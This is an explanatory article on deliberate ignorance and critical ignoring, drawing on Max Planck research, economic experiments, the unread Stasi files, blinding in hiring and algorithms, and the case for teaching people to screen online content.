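# Deliberate ignorance and critical ignoring: research from the Max Planck Center for Adaptive Rationality

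## The research center and its definition of deliberate ignorance

Deliberate ignorance is the conscious choice, by a person or a group, not to seek or use available information. Examples include a patient who takes a medical test but decides not to hear the result, and an orchestra that auditions candidates behind a screen. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the legal scholar Christoph Engel developed the concept in 2016. Much of the later work comes from the Center for Adaptive Rationality, which Hertwig directs at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. Researchers there, with colleagues elsewhere, later applied the idea to the internet and called it critical ignoring. People who practise it choose what to ignore online and where to direct their limited attention, to avoid low-quality and misleading content.

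### The Center and its people

The Center studies how people decide under uncertainty. Its researchers disagree with an assumption common in classic theories of rationality, that a single strategy, usually one that takes a lot of computation, is best in every situation. *Adaptive Rationality*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes an "adaptive toolbox" of simple strategies that people have evolved or learned. Many of these are heuristics, simple decision rules that use only part of the available information. A shopper who buys the one brand they recognise, without reading any labels, is using a heuristic. This rule works well where good products become well known, but badly where advertising makes poor ones famous.

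Ecological rationality is the view that a way of deciding is good or bad only relative to the environment in which it is used. It builds on Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which starts from the limits on what a mind can know and compute. Researchers at Adaptive Behavior and Cognition, an older center of the same institute, worked on both ideas with experiments, computer simulations and mathematical analysis. They argued that under uncertainty a gut feeling can lead to better results than an analysis of every alternative. If so, a person can sometimes decide well while ignoring information, which raises the question of when people should ignore it on purpose.

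Hertwig and Engel, who was then at the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods, wrote about deliberate ignorance in *Homo ignorans* (2016), published in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*. In 2017 they proposed the subject to the Ernst Strüngmann Forum, a series of interdisciplinary meetings. In March 2019 economists, psychologists, lawyers, historians, anthropologists and computer scientists met in Frankfurt for six days to discuss it. Their working groups asked what the deep structure of deliberate ignorance is, how to model it, when it is good or bad, and what follows for institutions. Hertwig and Engel edited the papers as *Deliberate Ignorance* (MIT Press, 2020), and the first chapter is a lightly adapted version of their 2016 article. The meeting was not meant to produce agreement, and the book contains more than one definition of deliberate ignorance.

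The work on the internet involves some different researchers. *Critical Ignoring as a Core Competence for Digital Citizens* (Kozyreva, Wineburg and colleagues, 2022) introduced critical ignoring. It appeared online in November 2022 and in print in 2023, so citations give either year. In the World Economic Forum's *Critical thinking is great, but in a world full of information* (2023), its four authors described themselves as a philosopher, two cognitive scientists and an education scientist. The philosopher is Anastasia Kozyreva, who has led research on cognition in online environments at the Berlin Center since 2023, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The education scientist, Sam Wineburg, is now an emeritus professor at Stanford and chief innovation officer of the Digital Inquiry Group, which he co-founded. The cognitive scientists are Stephan Lewandowsky, who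 holds the chair in cognitive psychology at the University of Bristol, and Hertwig.

Engel has since retired. The Collective Goods institute closed Engel's legal department and now concentrates on economics, as it announced in *New Name, New Focus* (2026). Its new name is the Max Planck Institute for Behavioral Economics.

### Boosting and the map of online tools

The Center also wants to help people make better decisions, preferably by boosting, which means building their own skills. A boost has to leave people with an ability they can use again. Nudging instead steers their behaviour through the design of choices. For example, an employer who enrols everyone in a pension plan unless they opt out is nudging, and this can work even on employees who never think about pensions.

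*Citizens Versus the Internet* (Kozyreva, Lewandowsky and Hertwig, 2020) illustrates this with drug advertising. A drug that lowers the chance of a stroke from 28 in 1,000 to 15 in 1,000, a difference of 1.3 percentage points, sounds highly effective when an advertisement says it cuts the chance by nearly half. Someone who has learned always to ask for absolute numbers finds out how large the difference is, and can ask the same question about other drugs.

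The review by Kozyreva and colleagues describes what psychology can offer internet users. It begins with four points at which a society can intervene: law and ethics, technology, education, and the psychological and social sciences. The last of these includes nudges, boosts and "technocognition", which means designing technology around what psychologists know about thinking. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK tried something like this when it made readers pass a short quiz on an article before commenting, which kept comments open to anyone willing to read the article first.

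The boosts fall into two groups. The first gives people more control over their digital surroundings. It includes self-nudging, which means changing those surroundings, such as phone settings, to make distractions less tempting. The review also lists deliberate ignorance in this group, as a tool for managing information. The second group strengthens reasoning and resistance to manipulation. It includes simple decision aids and inoculation, which prepares people for misleading techniques before they encounter them.

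The group a user needs depends on the threat. Platforms exploit people's sensitivity to rewards and build habits that are hard to control, and Kozyreva and colleagues think it would take superhuman ability to detect and resist every such attempt at influence. They recommend that users rearrange their surroundings or restrict their contact with certain sources. Against false claims, they rely more on reasoning, including lateral reading, which means leaving an unfamiliar source to check what others say about it before reading it. The 2022 article later presented both self-nudging and lateral reading as strategies of critical ignoring, although they belong to different groups here.

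The preference for boosts stems partly from the power of commercial designers, who control the platforms and can undo a well-meant nudge whenever they like but cannot so easily take away a skill. Kozyreva and colleagues acknowledge that boosts only work for people willing to make the effort, and that the effects of any behavioural intervention might be small. By 2020, experiments had tested some of the tools on their map. For others, the researchers relied on findings from neighbouring fields, such as research on self-control.

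### Why turning down free information is a puzzle

Recommending ignorance of any kind runs into a well-known result in decision theory, and Hertwig and Engel start from it. David Blackwell in 1953 and I. J. Good in 1967 showed that free information never lowers the expected utility of a lone decision maker who values it only for the choices it improves. Write u for utility, E for an expected value (an average weighted by probability) and "signal" for whatever the person might learn. Then:

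E[max over acts of E(u | signal)] − max over acts of E(u) ≥ 0

The first term is what the person can expect if they choose the best act after seeing the signal. The second is what they can expect if they choose the best act without seeing it. The difference cannot be negative, because a person who has seen the signal can still do what they would have done anyway. It is positive if the signal sometimes changes their choice for the better, and zero if the signal never changes their choice.

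In a simple example, the world is in one of two equally likely states, one good and one bad, and a person earns 10 points for correctly guessing which. Without information, they are right half the time and can expect 5 points. If they follow a free signal that is right 80% of the time, they can expect 8 points. The signal is therefore worth 3 points, and someone who cares only about points would accept it.

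Suppose, though, that the person feels dread whenever the signal indicates the bad state, and that this lowers their payoff by 7 points whatever they then guess. The signal indicates the bad state half the time, so dread reduces the average payoff from looking by 3.5 points, which is more than the 3 points gained from the information. Looking now yields 4.5 points on average and not looking yields 5, so not looking is the better choice.

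This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that people value information only for the choices it improves. But the case for ignorance is fragile. It depends on bad news hurting more than good news pleases. If good news brought relief worth 7 points, relief and dread would cancel out and the signal would again be worth 3 points. The case also depends on the signal's accuracy. With dread fixed at 7 points, a signal that was right 90% of the time would bring in 9 points, less 3.5 for dread, and the resulting 5.5 is more than the 5 points expected without the signal. The argument therefore justifies ignorance only for some people, depending on how they feel about the particular news and how accurate it is.

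Hertwig and Engel open their article with the example of James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who had his genome sequenced in 2007 but chose not to find out whether he carried a genetic risk factor for Alzheimer's disease. The Max Planck Society's *Deliberate ignorance* explains that the cost of the information played no part, because the sequencing was happening anyway. Watson also could have done little with the answer, since there was no effective treatment, so even mild dread would have been enough reason not to learn it.

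There are reasons besides dread why the theorem may not apply. It concerns a person deciding alone, but a negotiator who learns something may accidentally reveal it to the other side, as Sarah Auster and Jason Dana point out in the Frankfurt volume. It also assumes that people use what they learn correctly, but a hiring committee that knows a candidate's sex may not use that information correctly. This is the argument for blinding, which means withholding information from a decision maker because it could bias the decision. Hertwig and Engel sort such reasons into six functions of deliberate ignorance.

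### Two definitions

The 2016 definition covers any conscious choice, by a person or a group, "not to seek or use information (or knowledge)". Hertwig and Engel add that they are particularly interested in situations where getting the information costs almost nothing and the potential benefits are large. Thrift can't explain why people choose ignorance in these situations, as it can when information is expensive and useless to them.

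The addition describes a focus, however, and the definition itself has no condition about costs or benefits. Watson's case, the best-known example of deliberate ignorance, fits the definition better than the focus because the information was free but had little practical benefit.

The working group on deep structure, whose report the psychologist Barry Schwartz drafted with colleagues, instead defines deliberate ignorance as an intentional choice to create a barrier to information, for a short or long time. The barrier must block the same person or group that chose it. This excludes censorship and secrecy, which keep other people ignorant. Defining deliberate ignorance as a barrier also shifts attention from what people fail to do to what they set up. Schwartz and colleagues admit that both "deliberate" and "ignorance" remain ambiguous, and offer the definition as a way to identify clear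 cases.

The definitions also differ on information that someone already has. A judge who has heard inadmissible evidence and sets it aside is choosing not to use it, which is enough to count as deliberate ignorance under the 2016 wording. It is less clear what barrier the judge has created, since the judge still knows what the witness said.

### Cases at the boundary

Taking an HIV test and then deciding not to learn the result is deliberate ignorance under both definitions. The person could easily get the result, and it could be very valuable because treatment works and other people may be at risk. The person keeps a barrier in place by leaving the envelope sealed, perhaps only for a month. Someone who meant to pick up the result but kept putting it off would not qualify, because they never made the choice that both definitions require.

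An investor receives a report on their portfolio and files it unread because they are busy. Taken literally, the 2016 definition covers this if the investor consciously decided not to read the report. But it lies outside the situations that interest Hertwig and Engel most, because an hour is a lot for a busy person to give up. The definition by Schwartz and colleagues most naturally excludes it, because the investor wanted to save time and was not trying to keep themselves from seeing the numbers. If the investor instead files the report because the market has just fallen and they would rather not see the damage, both definitions count this as deliberate ignorance. An observer would see the same behavior in both cases, so researchers who want to measure deliberate ignorance have to ask people for their reasons, or make the information so easy to get that being busy no longer explains much.

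Forgetting differs from deliberate ignorance because people do not normally choose it. The two are confused because writers on history often speak of a duty to forget after a civil war or a dictatorship, a usage Dagmar Ellerbrock and Hertwig discuss in their chapter on twentieth-century Germany. In the technical sense, forgetting is the apparent loss or alteration of something a person has already stored in memory. The historians mean an agreement among those in power not to examine or prosecute past crimes, while individual memories persist. That agreement is a collective choice and so counts as deliberate ignorance. Still, forgetting and deliberate ignorance can serve similar ends, and Lael Schooler asks in another chapter whether forgetting might have some of the same benefits, for instance by relieving an overloaded mind.

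Psychologists and economists also use the term information avoidance, which overlaps heavily with deliberate ignorance but usually suggests that a person is avoiding news they fear. Kozyreva and colleagues describe a patient with a serious illness who does not ask for a prognosis. One can see this as an irrational attempt to escape a bleak future, or as a legitimate wish not to live with a timeline that may be wrong. The term deliberate ignorance leaves that question open, which seems to justify having a separate term. It also covers cases that involve no fear, such as the orchestra's screen. It does not cover a person who looks away out of habit, without deciding to, though that person may be avoiding information.

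Heuristics are the hardest case, given where the concept comes from. A shopper who buys the familiar brand leaves free and possibly useful information unread, but Engel and Hertwig hold that using a heuristic is not deliberate ignorance. The definition supports their view because it requires a conscious choice about information. The shopper chooses a brand, using a quick rule that doesn't involve reading the labels. They need not have considered the labels at all, and would not mind if someone read one out. The exclusion is also practical, because almost every decision leaves something out, and a concept that covered all of them would no longer single out the puzzling cases.

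The legal scholar Lewis Kornhauser shows that what counts as deliberate ignorance depends heavily on the meaning of "deliberate". It can mean that a choice was merely intentional or, more strongly, that the person reasoned about it. In *Reflections on Deliberate Ignorance*, Kornhauser also separates a direct decision not to know some fact from an indirect one, in which a person decides to learn something else instead. A woman whose relative has Huntington's disease decides directly if she chooses not to find out whether she carries the gene. If indirect decisions also count, the definition includes the busy investor and anyone else who knowingly adopts a rule for what to skip.

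Internet users are mostly in the investor's position, because reading takes attention and much of what they skip is worth little. Few of their choices resemble leaving an HIV test result unopened. When Kozyreva and colleagues recommend deliberate ignorance online, they rely on the broad wording of the 2016 definition and set aside its original focus on valuable information that is easy to get.

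## What deliberate ignorance is for and when it is justified

Hertwig and Engel list six functions of deliberate ignorance: regulating emotions and avoiding regret, keeping suspense, protecting performance, gaining a strategic advantage, securing impartiality, and managing limited attention. The usual result about free information applies to a person who decides alone, gets information at no cost, uses it correctly, and values it only for the choices it improves. In each of the six cases, one of these assumptions is false, so the result does not apply.

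### The six functions

People can use deliberate ignorance to regulate their emotions. Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disorder that almost everyone with the gene eventually develops. In *Why people choose deliberate ignorance in times of societal transformation*, Hertwig and Ellerbrock (2022) report that no more than a quarter of people at high risk take the genetic test. The result would help them plan, but many would rather live with uncertainty than with bad news. This contradicts the assumption that information matters to people only because it helps them make choices.

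The choice not to know may also rest on a poor forecast of one's feelings. Brown and Walasek, in *Models of Deliberate Ignorance in Individual Choice*, distinguish getting the news from the long period of living with it. Someone deciding whether to take the test may vividly picture the doctor's office and give little thought to how they will feel a year later, once they have adapted. The wish to manage emotions can also lead people to seek information. *The pain of suspecting and the comforts of knowing the worst* (2026) describes people who seek out distressing and useless information because they find uncertainty harder to bear.

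The same assumption fails when people enjoy suspense. Someone with a lottery ticket may put off checking the numbers because they like hoping, and they lose nothing by waiting.

Protecting performance is different because the person wants the information only for the decision but would use it badly. Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva (2024), in *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, cite an experiment in which people saw an adviser's estimate before making their own. They moved towards the adviser's estimate, then took the agreement as a sign that the adviser was right. A second doctor reading an X-ray can avoid this by not looking at the first doctor's diagnosis.

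Deliberate ignorance can also protect impartiality. It guards against the same weakness, but the aim is to be fair to the person being judged. For example, American courts usually keep a defendant's criminal record out of the decision on guilt, then use it when deciding the sentence.

Taking in information uses attention, and deliberate ignorance can save it. Someone who reads one newspaper in the morning and ignores the updates during the day saves time, even if they miss a few useful ones. Critical ignoring relies mainly on this function.

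The strategic function covers four situations, including bargaining and self-discipline. In bargaining, negotiators cannot give away what they don't know. In self-discipline, people act strategically toward their own future selves. A student who avoids finding out whether the teacher grants extensions has one less reason to put off the work. This case violates the assumption that the same person, with the same preferences, makes every decision.

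Ignorance can also help people escape liability or responsibility. A company might not test a product for a hazard because the law punishes sellers more harshly if they knew about it. This violates an assumption of the standard result, that the payoff from an act does not depend on what the person knew. Courts in many countries try to remove this advantage by treating people who deliberately avoided a fact as if they had known it. People can escape responsibility in a similar way, but the penalty they avoid is blame or guilt.

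Brown and Walasek compared these functions with mathematical models of ignorance and found that one group of models fits them badly. In those models, people avoid information that conflicts with their other beliefs or their self-image. Such avoidance overlaps only partly with the strategic function, though it may explain much of what happens when people avoid responsibility.

### Ignorance as an excuse

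Kuang, Dana and Weber studied this in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* with a version of the dictator game, in which one person decides how much money each of two people gets and the other has no say. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) describes the design. The chooser sees that option A pays them $6 and option B pays them $5. They know that the other person will get $1 from one option and $5 from the other, but not which is which. Before choosing, they can click a button to find out, at no cost, or they can choose without finding out.

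| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Interests conflict | Chooser $6, recipient $1 | Chooser $5, recipient $5 |
| Interests agree | Chooser $6, recipient $5 | Chooser $5, recipient $1 |

The two rows are equally likely. A chooser who takes A without looking gets $6, and the recipient gets $3 on average. A chooser who looks, and then picks whichever option gives the recipient $5, gets $5.50 on average. Looking and acting fairly therefore costs the chooser an average of 50 cents and gives the recipient an average of $2 more.

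In the original experiment, 44% of choosers never looked. This alone doesn't show that they wanted an excuse, because a completely selfish person would take A either way and has no use for the information. Better evidence comes from comparing them with people who could see all the payoffs from the start. If ignorance made no difference to behaviour, both groups would be equally generous.

*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) is the first meta-analysis of experiments in which people can avoid learning how their choices affect others. It combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. About 40% avoided information they could easily have had, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when people were given the information. So some people will give up money for a stranger when they know it helps, but keep it when they can avoid finding out.

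In 14 of the meta-analysis's studies that Grossman and Hua examined, the rate of ignorance ranged from 16% to 73% and was 45% across all 3,332 participants. Small changes in design affect the rate. In an experiment Grossman ran in 2014, ignorance was most common when people had to click to see the payoffs, less common when they had to actively choose between looking and not looking, and least common when the payoffs appeared by default.

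This may be because an excuse works less well for someone who has to say outright that they don't want to know, or because some people click through the screens without thinking. Grossman and Hua accept that inattention could explain a sizable part of the ignorance in these experiments. If so, the 40% includes people who never made the conscious choice that the definition of deliberate ignorance requires. Two studies in the meta-analysis suggest that people use ignorance as an excuse. According to the British Psychological Society, these studies asked people whether they wanted the information only after they had shown how altruistic they were, when ignorance could no longer serve as an excuse. About 80% then wanted it.

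### The unread Stasi files

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, kept files on millions of people. By 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time employees and 200,000 unofficial informants, some of whom spied on friends and relatives. A law passed in December 1991 allows people to apply to read their own files.

Hertwig and Ellerbrock used a representative survey of 2,317 people who had lived in East Germany and were at least 25 when the Berlin Wall fell. Of these, 973 thought the Stasi might have kept a file on them, but only 277 of that group had applied to see it. Extrapolating to the population suggests that about 5.25 million people could have expected to find a file, while the archive had received 2.17 million applications by the end of 2020. The estimate is rough, and not everyone who hadn't applied had decided against seeing their file.

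To find out why people stayed away, the researchers turned to volunteers who believed they had a file and had chosen not to apply. They showed 134 of them a list of 15 possible reasons, and people could pick as many as they liked. These were the most common:

| Reason for not reading the file | Share |
|---|---|
| The information is no longer relevant to my life | 78.4% |
| A colleague may have been an informant | 58.2% |
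| A friend or relative may have been an informant | 54.5% |
| I might find it harder to trust people | 44.0% |
| The application involves too much bureaucracy | 40.3% |
| I already know what is in it | 38.8% |
| It is wrong to see East Germany only in terms of the Stasi | 38.1% |

The most common answer is misleading on its own. Of the 105 people who called the information irrelevant, only one gave no other reason, and 73 also worried that someone close to them had been an informant. Longer interviews with another 22 people suggest what people meant by "irrelevant". One man used the words "relevance" or "relevant" 21 times, arguing that the file could not change the past, but he also said that such knowledge could haunt a person for life and destroy friendships. Another blamed the paperwork, but he had filled in the form more than once without sending it, and he then said he did not want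 to read who had betrayed him.

Some people refused to read their files for political reasons. One man who had remained loyal to East Germany objected to asking the reunified state for permission to see something he regarded as his own.

The participants were explaining a decision they may have made decades earlier, and they may not know their real motives. The percentages are therefore a better guide to how people justify the choice than to what caused it. The stated reasons still matter, as Hertwig and Ellerbrock point out, because people use them to explain their lives to themselves and others. The participants had volunteered in response to newspaper and radio interviews about the project, so people who were ashamed of their past, or had never thought much about their file, may be missing. Only 8.2% said they feared a reminder of their own shameful behaviour. None of the 22 interviewees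 reported severe abuse such as imprisonment, so the study provides little evidence about the Stasi's worst-treated victims.

Several of the people interviewed suspected a particular friend or relative, but none of them considered that the file might clear that person. Overlooking this possibility makes ignorance look better than it may be.

### Judging a choice not to know

Roland Jahn, who later ran the Stasi archive, thought nobody should voluntarily give up a chance to know something. The East German state had imprisoned him, and his file revealed that his lawyer at the time had been an informant. Hertwig and Ellerbrock are more sympathetic to people who chose not to read their files. They argue that one cannot judge the choice without knowing what a person is trying to protect, and that many of these people had ethically defensible reasons, such as keeping peace in a family. They also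 accept that a society needs the truth to right past wrongs.

Whether deliberate ignorance is justified depends largely on who bears the consequences. Under John Stuart Mill's harm principle, society may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others, so it must let a patient choose ignorance, even unwisely, if the choice affects only their own life. Medical ethicists defend a similar right not to know, especially for genetic results. Neither idea protects officials who ignored signs of child abuse in schools and sports clubs, an example Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva use to show that ignorance can prolong injustice.

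An economist might instead call ignorance efficient when its total benefits, counted across everyone, exceed its total costs. Ignorance in the dictator game fails this test. On average, choosing A without looking gives the two people $9 in total, while looking and acting fairly gives them $10.50. But if not looking gained the chooser $3 and still cost the recipient $2, ignorance would be efficient, even though the recipient had not agreed to it and received no compensation. The total doesn't show who gains and who loses, which is a serious objection to this test when the person who benefits from ignorance also chose it.

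Choosing not to collect an HIV test result is hard to judge because the patient and their partners both have strong claims. In one study that Hertwig and Ellerbrock cite, up to 55% of people tested did not return for their result, though some may have forgotten or been busy. Patients have good reason to want control over frightening information about their own bodies. Their partners also have an interest in the result, because effective treatment also prevents sexual transmission.

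However, a patient who leaves the envelope sealed can infect others only through what they do next. If they take every precaution they would take after a positive result, they risk mainly their own health, and Mill's principle gives others little ground to interfere. But the right not to know does not entitle them to put other people at risk by behaving as though the result were negative. Even then, clinics may not be justified in forcing people to hear their results, since this could discourage others from taking the test.

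### Blinding and the orchestra evidence

Ignorance is easier to defend when it protects other people from the chooser's bias. Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva want individuals and institutions to use blinding more, as scientific journals do when they hide the names of authors and reviewers from each other. They base this on the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what position they will have in it.

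They also rely on the best-known evidence for blinding, which comes from orchestra auditions held behind a screen. Goldin and Rouse (1997), in *Orchestrating Impartiality*, compared how the same musicians did with and without the screen. They reported that the screen raised a woman's chance of getting through certain preliminary rounds by 50%, and that the switch to blind auditions could explain 30% to 55% of the rise in women's share of new hires since 1970.

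Critics have since disputed these numbers. The Jakarta Post's *Can blind auditions help women succeed?* (2019) reports that the statistician Andrew Gelman could not work out where the 50% came from. Goldin answered that it applies only to musicians who auditioned both with and without a screen, and only to some rounds. In *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination*, Jonatan Pallesen finds no statistically significant evidence that the screens helped women. Goldin and Rouse wrote, in the version they published in 2000, that some estimates had large standard errors and that one persistent effect went the other way, but they still thought the weight of the evidence favoured the screen. The data are consistent with a real benefit, but they do not support the unqualified claim by Hertwig and colleagues that screens increased the proportion of women.

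Elsewhere, the effect of blinding depends on whom the existing bias favours. In a trial with more than 2,000 managers in the Australian public service, hiding applicants' sex made women less likely to reach the shortlist. *Another look at blind auditions and sexism in orchestra hiring* (2019), from the advocacy group Independent Women, explains that many of the managers had already been favouring women slightly, and blinding removed that preference.

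Hiding applicants' race or gender also cannot correct a biased test. Suppose a test gives women five points less than equally able men. A woman who scores 78 is as able as a man who scores 83, but an employer who sees only the scores will prefer a less able man who scores 80. *Bias Is Not Color Blind* (2025) and Rabinovitch, in *When 'blind' selection works*, both make this argument for using race or gender to adjust the scores. The adjustment depends on knowing how large the test's bias is, since an employer who guesses wrong adds a new bias.

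### Blinding algorithms

A programmer can leave race or gender out of an algorithm's data, so an algorithm seems easier to blind than a manager. But the algorithm may infer them from other data, such as postal codes, which are a good clue to race where housing is segregated. Hertwig and colleagues accept this objection, and some of their examples show that the problem goes beyond such clues.

One widely used American algorithm chose patients for extra care without using their race. It predicted health-care costs as a stand-in for illness. Black patients had less access to care, so hospitals and insurers had spent less on them, and the algorithm gave them lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. Removing every clue to race would not have fixed the underlying fault, which was using costs to measure illness.

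In other cases, including the missing attribute would have helped. Women reoffend less often than men with the same age, criminal history and drug use, so a risk score that ignores gender overestimates women's risk. Adding gender would allow courts to detain fewer people before trial without reducing public safety.

Hertwig and colleagues therefore recommend testing both blinded and unblinded versions of an algorithm in the setting where people will use it. They prefer simple models whose inputs experts choose and can inspect, and they would ask the public which information to leave out. They also propose limiting what companies may infer about people, as well as what data companies may collect. These proposals make bias easier to find, but someone still has to decide what a fair result would be.

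Asking a decision maker to disregard information they have already seen is a weak substitute for blinding. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this on two older language models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B. They wrote 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender to make 520 versions. They measured how far each answer moved from the one the same model gave when it was not told the person's race or gender.

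For Qwen, the average gap was 1.34 on a logarithmic scale, enough to change the odds of a "yes" nearly fourfold. Telling the model to ignore race and gender increased the gap to 2.49, and asking what it would have decided without knowing them increased it to 5.46. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern. Some average differences between groups shrank, but individual decisions moved further from the blind ones.

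Real blinding, in which the model sent a version of the case without race or gender to a fresh copy of itself and used the answer, worked better. The models did not always blind the case fully. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in a third of the requests it sent. The method also takes the blind answer as the standard of fairness, so it would not detect discrimination by postal code.

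### Whether people choose to be blind

People cannot consult a version of themselves that has not seen the information, so they have to avoid it in the first place, and many don't. Fath, Larrick and Soll (2018), in *Blinding curiosity*, asked participants to rate the attractiveness of paintings and let them decide whether to see an artist's name first. About 60% looked, and those who saw a famous name gave higher ratings. The effect was small, but the participants could easily have avoided it.

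Fath, Zhang and Larrick (2025), in *Self-blinding and the benefits of willful ignorance*, trace such choices to curiosity and to mistaken beliefs about how useful the information is. The two causes call for different remedies. An employer who overrates the value of a photograph may change their mind after learning how it biases decisions. An employer who is merely curious may already know this and look anyway, so leaving the photograph out of the file would help more.

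## The argument for critical ignoring

Schools teach students to read a text closely before they judge it. In *To navigate the dangers of the web, you need critical thinking*, Wineburg (2021) argued that this habit fails online, where anyone can make a website look scholarly. A reader without expert knowledge learns little by studying such a site and often does better to ignore it. Wineburg called this critical ignoring and developed the idea with Kozyreva, Lewandowsky and Hertwig the following year.

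In their 2022 article, quoted at length in Nieman Lab's *What's the best way to deal with a flood of misinformation?* (2022), they define critical ignoring as a type of deliberate ignorance in which people selectively filter and block out information to control their information environment and see less false or low-quality information. They also define it more briefly as "choosing what to ignore and where to invest one's limited attentional capacities". This version doesn't mention quality, so it would also cover someone who skips an excellent article to finish their work.

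People use critical ignoring to decide whether a claim deserves examination before they use critical thinking to examine it. Suppose a video recommends a vitamin as a cure for diabetes. A critical thinker asks what evidence there is and whether the reasoning holds. Someone practising critical ignoring checks who made the video and closes it if the maker sells the vitamin. Kozyreva and her co-authors want people to learn both skills.

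### Critical ignoring and deliberate ignorance

Critical ignoring counts as deliberate ignorance only under the broad 2016 definition, since much of what people skip online is worth little and takes time to read. Its three strategies don't fit even that definition equally well. Someone who self-nudges by muting their phone for the evening consciously makes themselves less likely to notice new messages. Lateral reading fits less well, because a person leaves a page unread only while they find out more about its publisher, and they may come back to it.

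The do-not-feed-the-trolls heuristic, the rule of not answering people who provoke or deceive to get attention, fits the concept of deliberate ignorance worst, because the target has usually read the insult already and withholds only a reply. Counting this as a choice not to use information would make the term cover anyone who leaves an email unanswered.

Kozyreva and colleagues also want people to form "new mental habits". Deliberate ignorance requires a conscious choice, so a person who has mastered critical ignoring and skips clickbait without thinking no longer meets the definition. It seems more accurate to call critical ignoring a skill of managing attention that sometimes involves deliberate ignorance.

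### The argument in five steps

The case for teaching this skill runs as follows:

1. People have too little attention for all the information that competes for it.
2. Many people and companies online profit from seizing attention, often with poor content.
3. A person who examines such content closely has already given its makers what they want.
4. People can tell at little cost what to ignore.
5. They can learn to do this.

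Schools should therefore teach it.

The claim that attention is scarce is the easiest part of the argument to defend. Hertwig, Kozyreva and colleagues (2023), in *‘Critical Ignoring’ May Be Just as Vital as Critical Thinking*, point out that anyone who thought critically about every source would have no time left to read the good ones. They also cite an analysis of Twitter in which a hashtag stayed popular for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. Those figures show that public topics were changing faster. They don't show that individuals have less attention than before, but the argument requires only that attention is limited.

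Platforms make money by selling advertisers access to their users' attention. They earn more the longer people stay, and material that arouses curiosity or anger keeps people there.

A publisher paid for each view earns money even from sceptical readers. Propagandists want people to believe their claims, but they may also gain from readers who study a claim and reject it. *Misinformation and the Limits of Individual Responsibility* (Millar, 2021) cites evidence that falsehoods affect people who reject them. In one experiment, people who recognised a news story as false rated it less inaccurate each time they saw it. In another, people's estimates of the scientific consensus became more accurate after they learned that 97% of climate scientists think humans are causing climate change, but the improvement vanished when they then read that no consensus existed.

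### A worked example

To illustrate what a reader could gain by screening, suppose they have 60 minutes, each item takes 5 minutes to read, and one item in three is sound. If they read whatever comes, they get through 12 items, of which 4 are sound.

Now suppose they first spend 20 seconds screening each of 30 items. This takes 10 minutes and leaves 50 minutes for reading 10 items. Ten of the 30 items are sound, so if they screened perfectly, they could spend the rest of the hour on sound material.

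A more realistic reader makes mistakes. If they wrongly reject 30% of the sound items and let through 20% of the unsound ones, 7 sound and 4 unsound items pass. They have time to read 10 of these 11, and about 6 of those will be sound.

| | Sound items read | Unsound items read | Sound items wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Perfect screening | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Screening with mistakes | about 6 | about 4 | 3 |

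The gain depends on how accurately the reader screens. If they still let through 70% of the sound items but also just over half of the unsound ones, they end up with about 4 sound items, the same as without screening.

The result also depends on how quickly the reader checks. If each check takes a minute, the reader has time to check about 21 items and read about 8, of which 5 are sound. A full check may take longer, since Wineburg, in an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Education, advised spending up to a minute on an unfamiliar website before leaving it to search for what others say. But a reader who has checked a publisher once does not need to check it again for its next article.

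Screening has another drawback that the table leaves out. The reader who screens glances at 20 unsound items, while the one who doesn't sees only 8 but reads them in full. If false claims become more believable each time people see them, as the experiment Millar cites suggests, those glances may do some harm. Blocking a bad source in advance avoids this exposure.

### How much poor content people see

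Screening helps less when most content is good. If nine items in ten were sound, a person who read whatever came would get about 11 sound items in the hour, while someone who spent the first 10 minutes screening would get at most 10.

Most people see far less false content than the example assumes. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies that measured what people saw online. Untrustworthy websites received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites around the 2016 election. Between 2017 and 2021, they accounted for 0.1% to 4.4% of web traffic in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. But Americans estimate that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation.

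Large view counts can be misleading without the overall number of views for comparison. Millar cites a study in which Facebook pages that spread misinformation averaged hundreds of millions of monthly views before the 2020 election. But Budak and colleagues note that the 20 most viewed Facebook posts in the United States in the first quarter of 2023 had 776.3 million views combined, only 0.04% of all US Facebook views that quarter.

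Exposure to false content is also highly concentrated. Around the 2016 election, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites. Less than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of vaccine-sceptical content between 2016 and 2019. Budak and colleagues conclude that false and inflammatory content mostly reaches a small fringe with strong motives to look for it. This is a problem for critical ignoring, because most people see little false content and the few who see the most don't want to avoid it.

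Most of these measurements classify whole websites, so they count accurate articles on unreliable sites and miss false ones on reliable sites. They capture little of what people see in mobile apps, and there is less research outside the United States and Western Europe. They also cover only false or extreme content, whereas critical ignoring is also a defence against distraction, including by accurate content such as celebrity gossip. The findings therefore weaken the case for critical ignoring as a protection against falsehood more than the case for it as a way to save time.

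Most of the data also predate the spread of AI-generated text and images. By 2026 journalists were recommending critical ignoring as a response to "AI slop". The Week's *Critical ignoring* quotes the psychologist Sander van der Linden, who expects such material to make the skill more important. Mims, in *Critical Ignoring*, describes online information as so abundant and so poor that it is essentially noise. These are informed opinions, but a large supply of poor content doesn't show how much of it people see, and Budak and colleagues found that people often overestimate that exposure.

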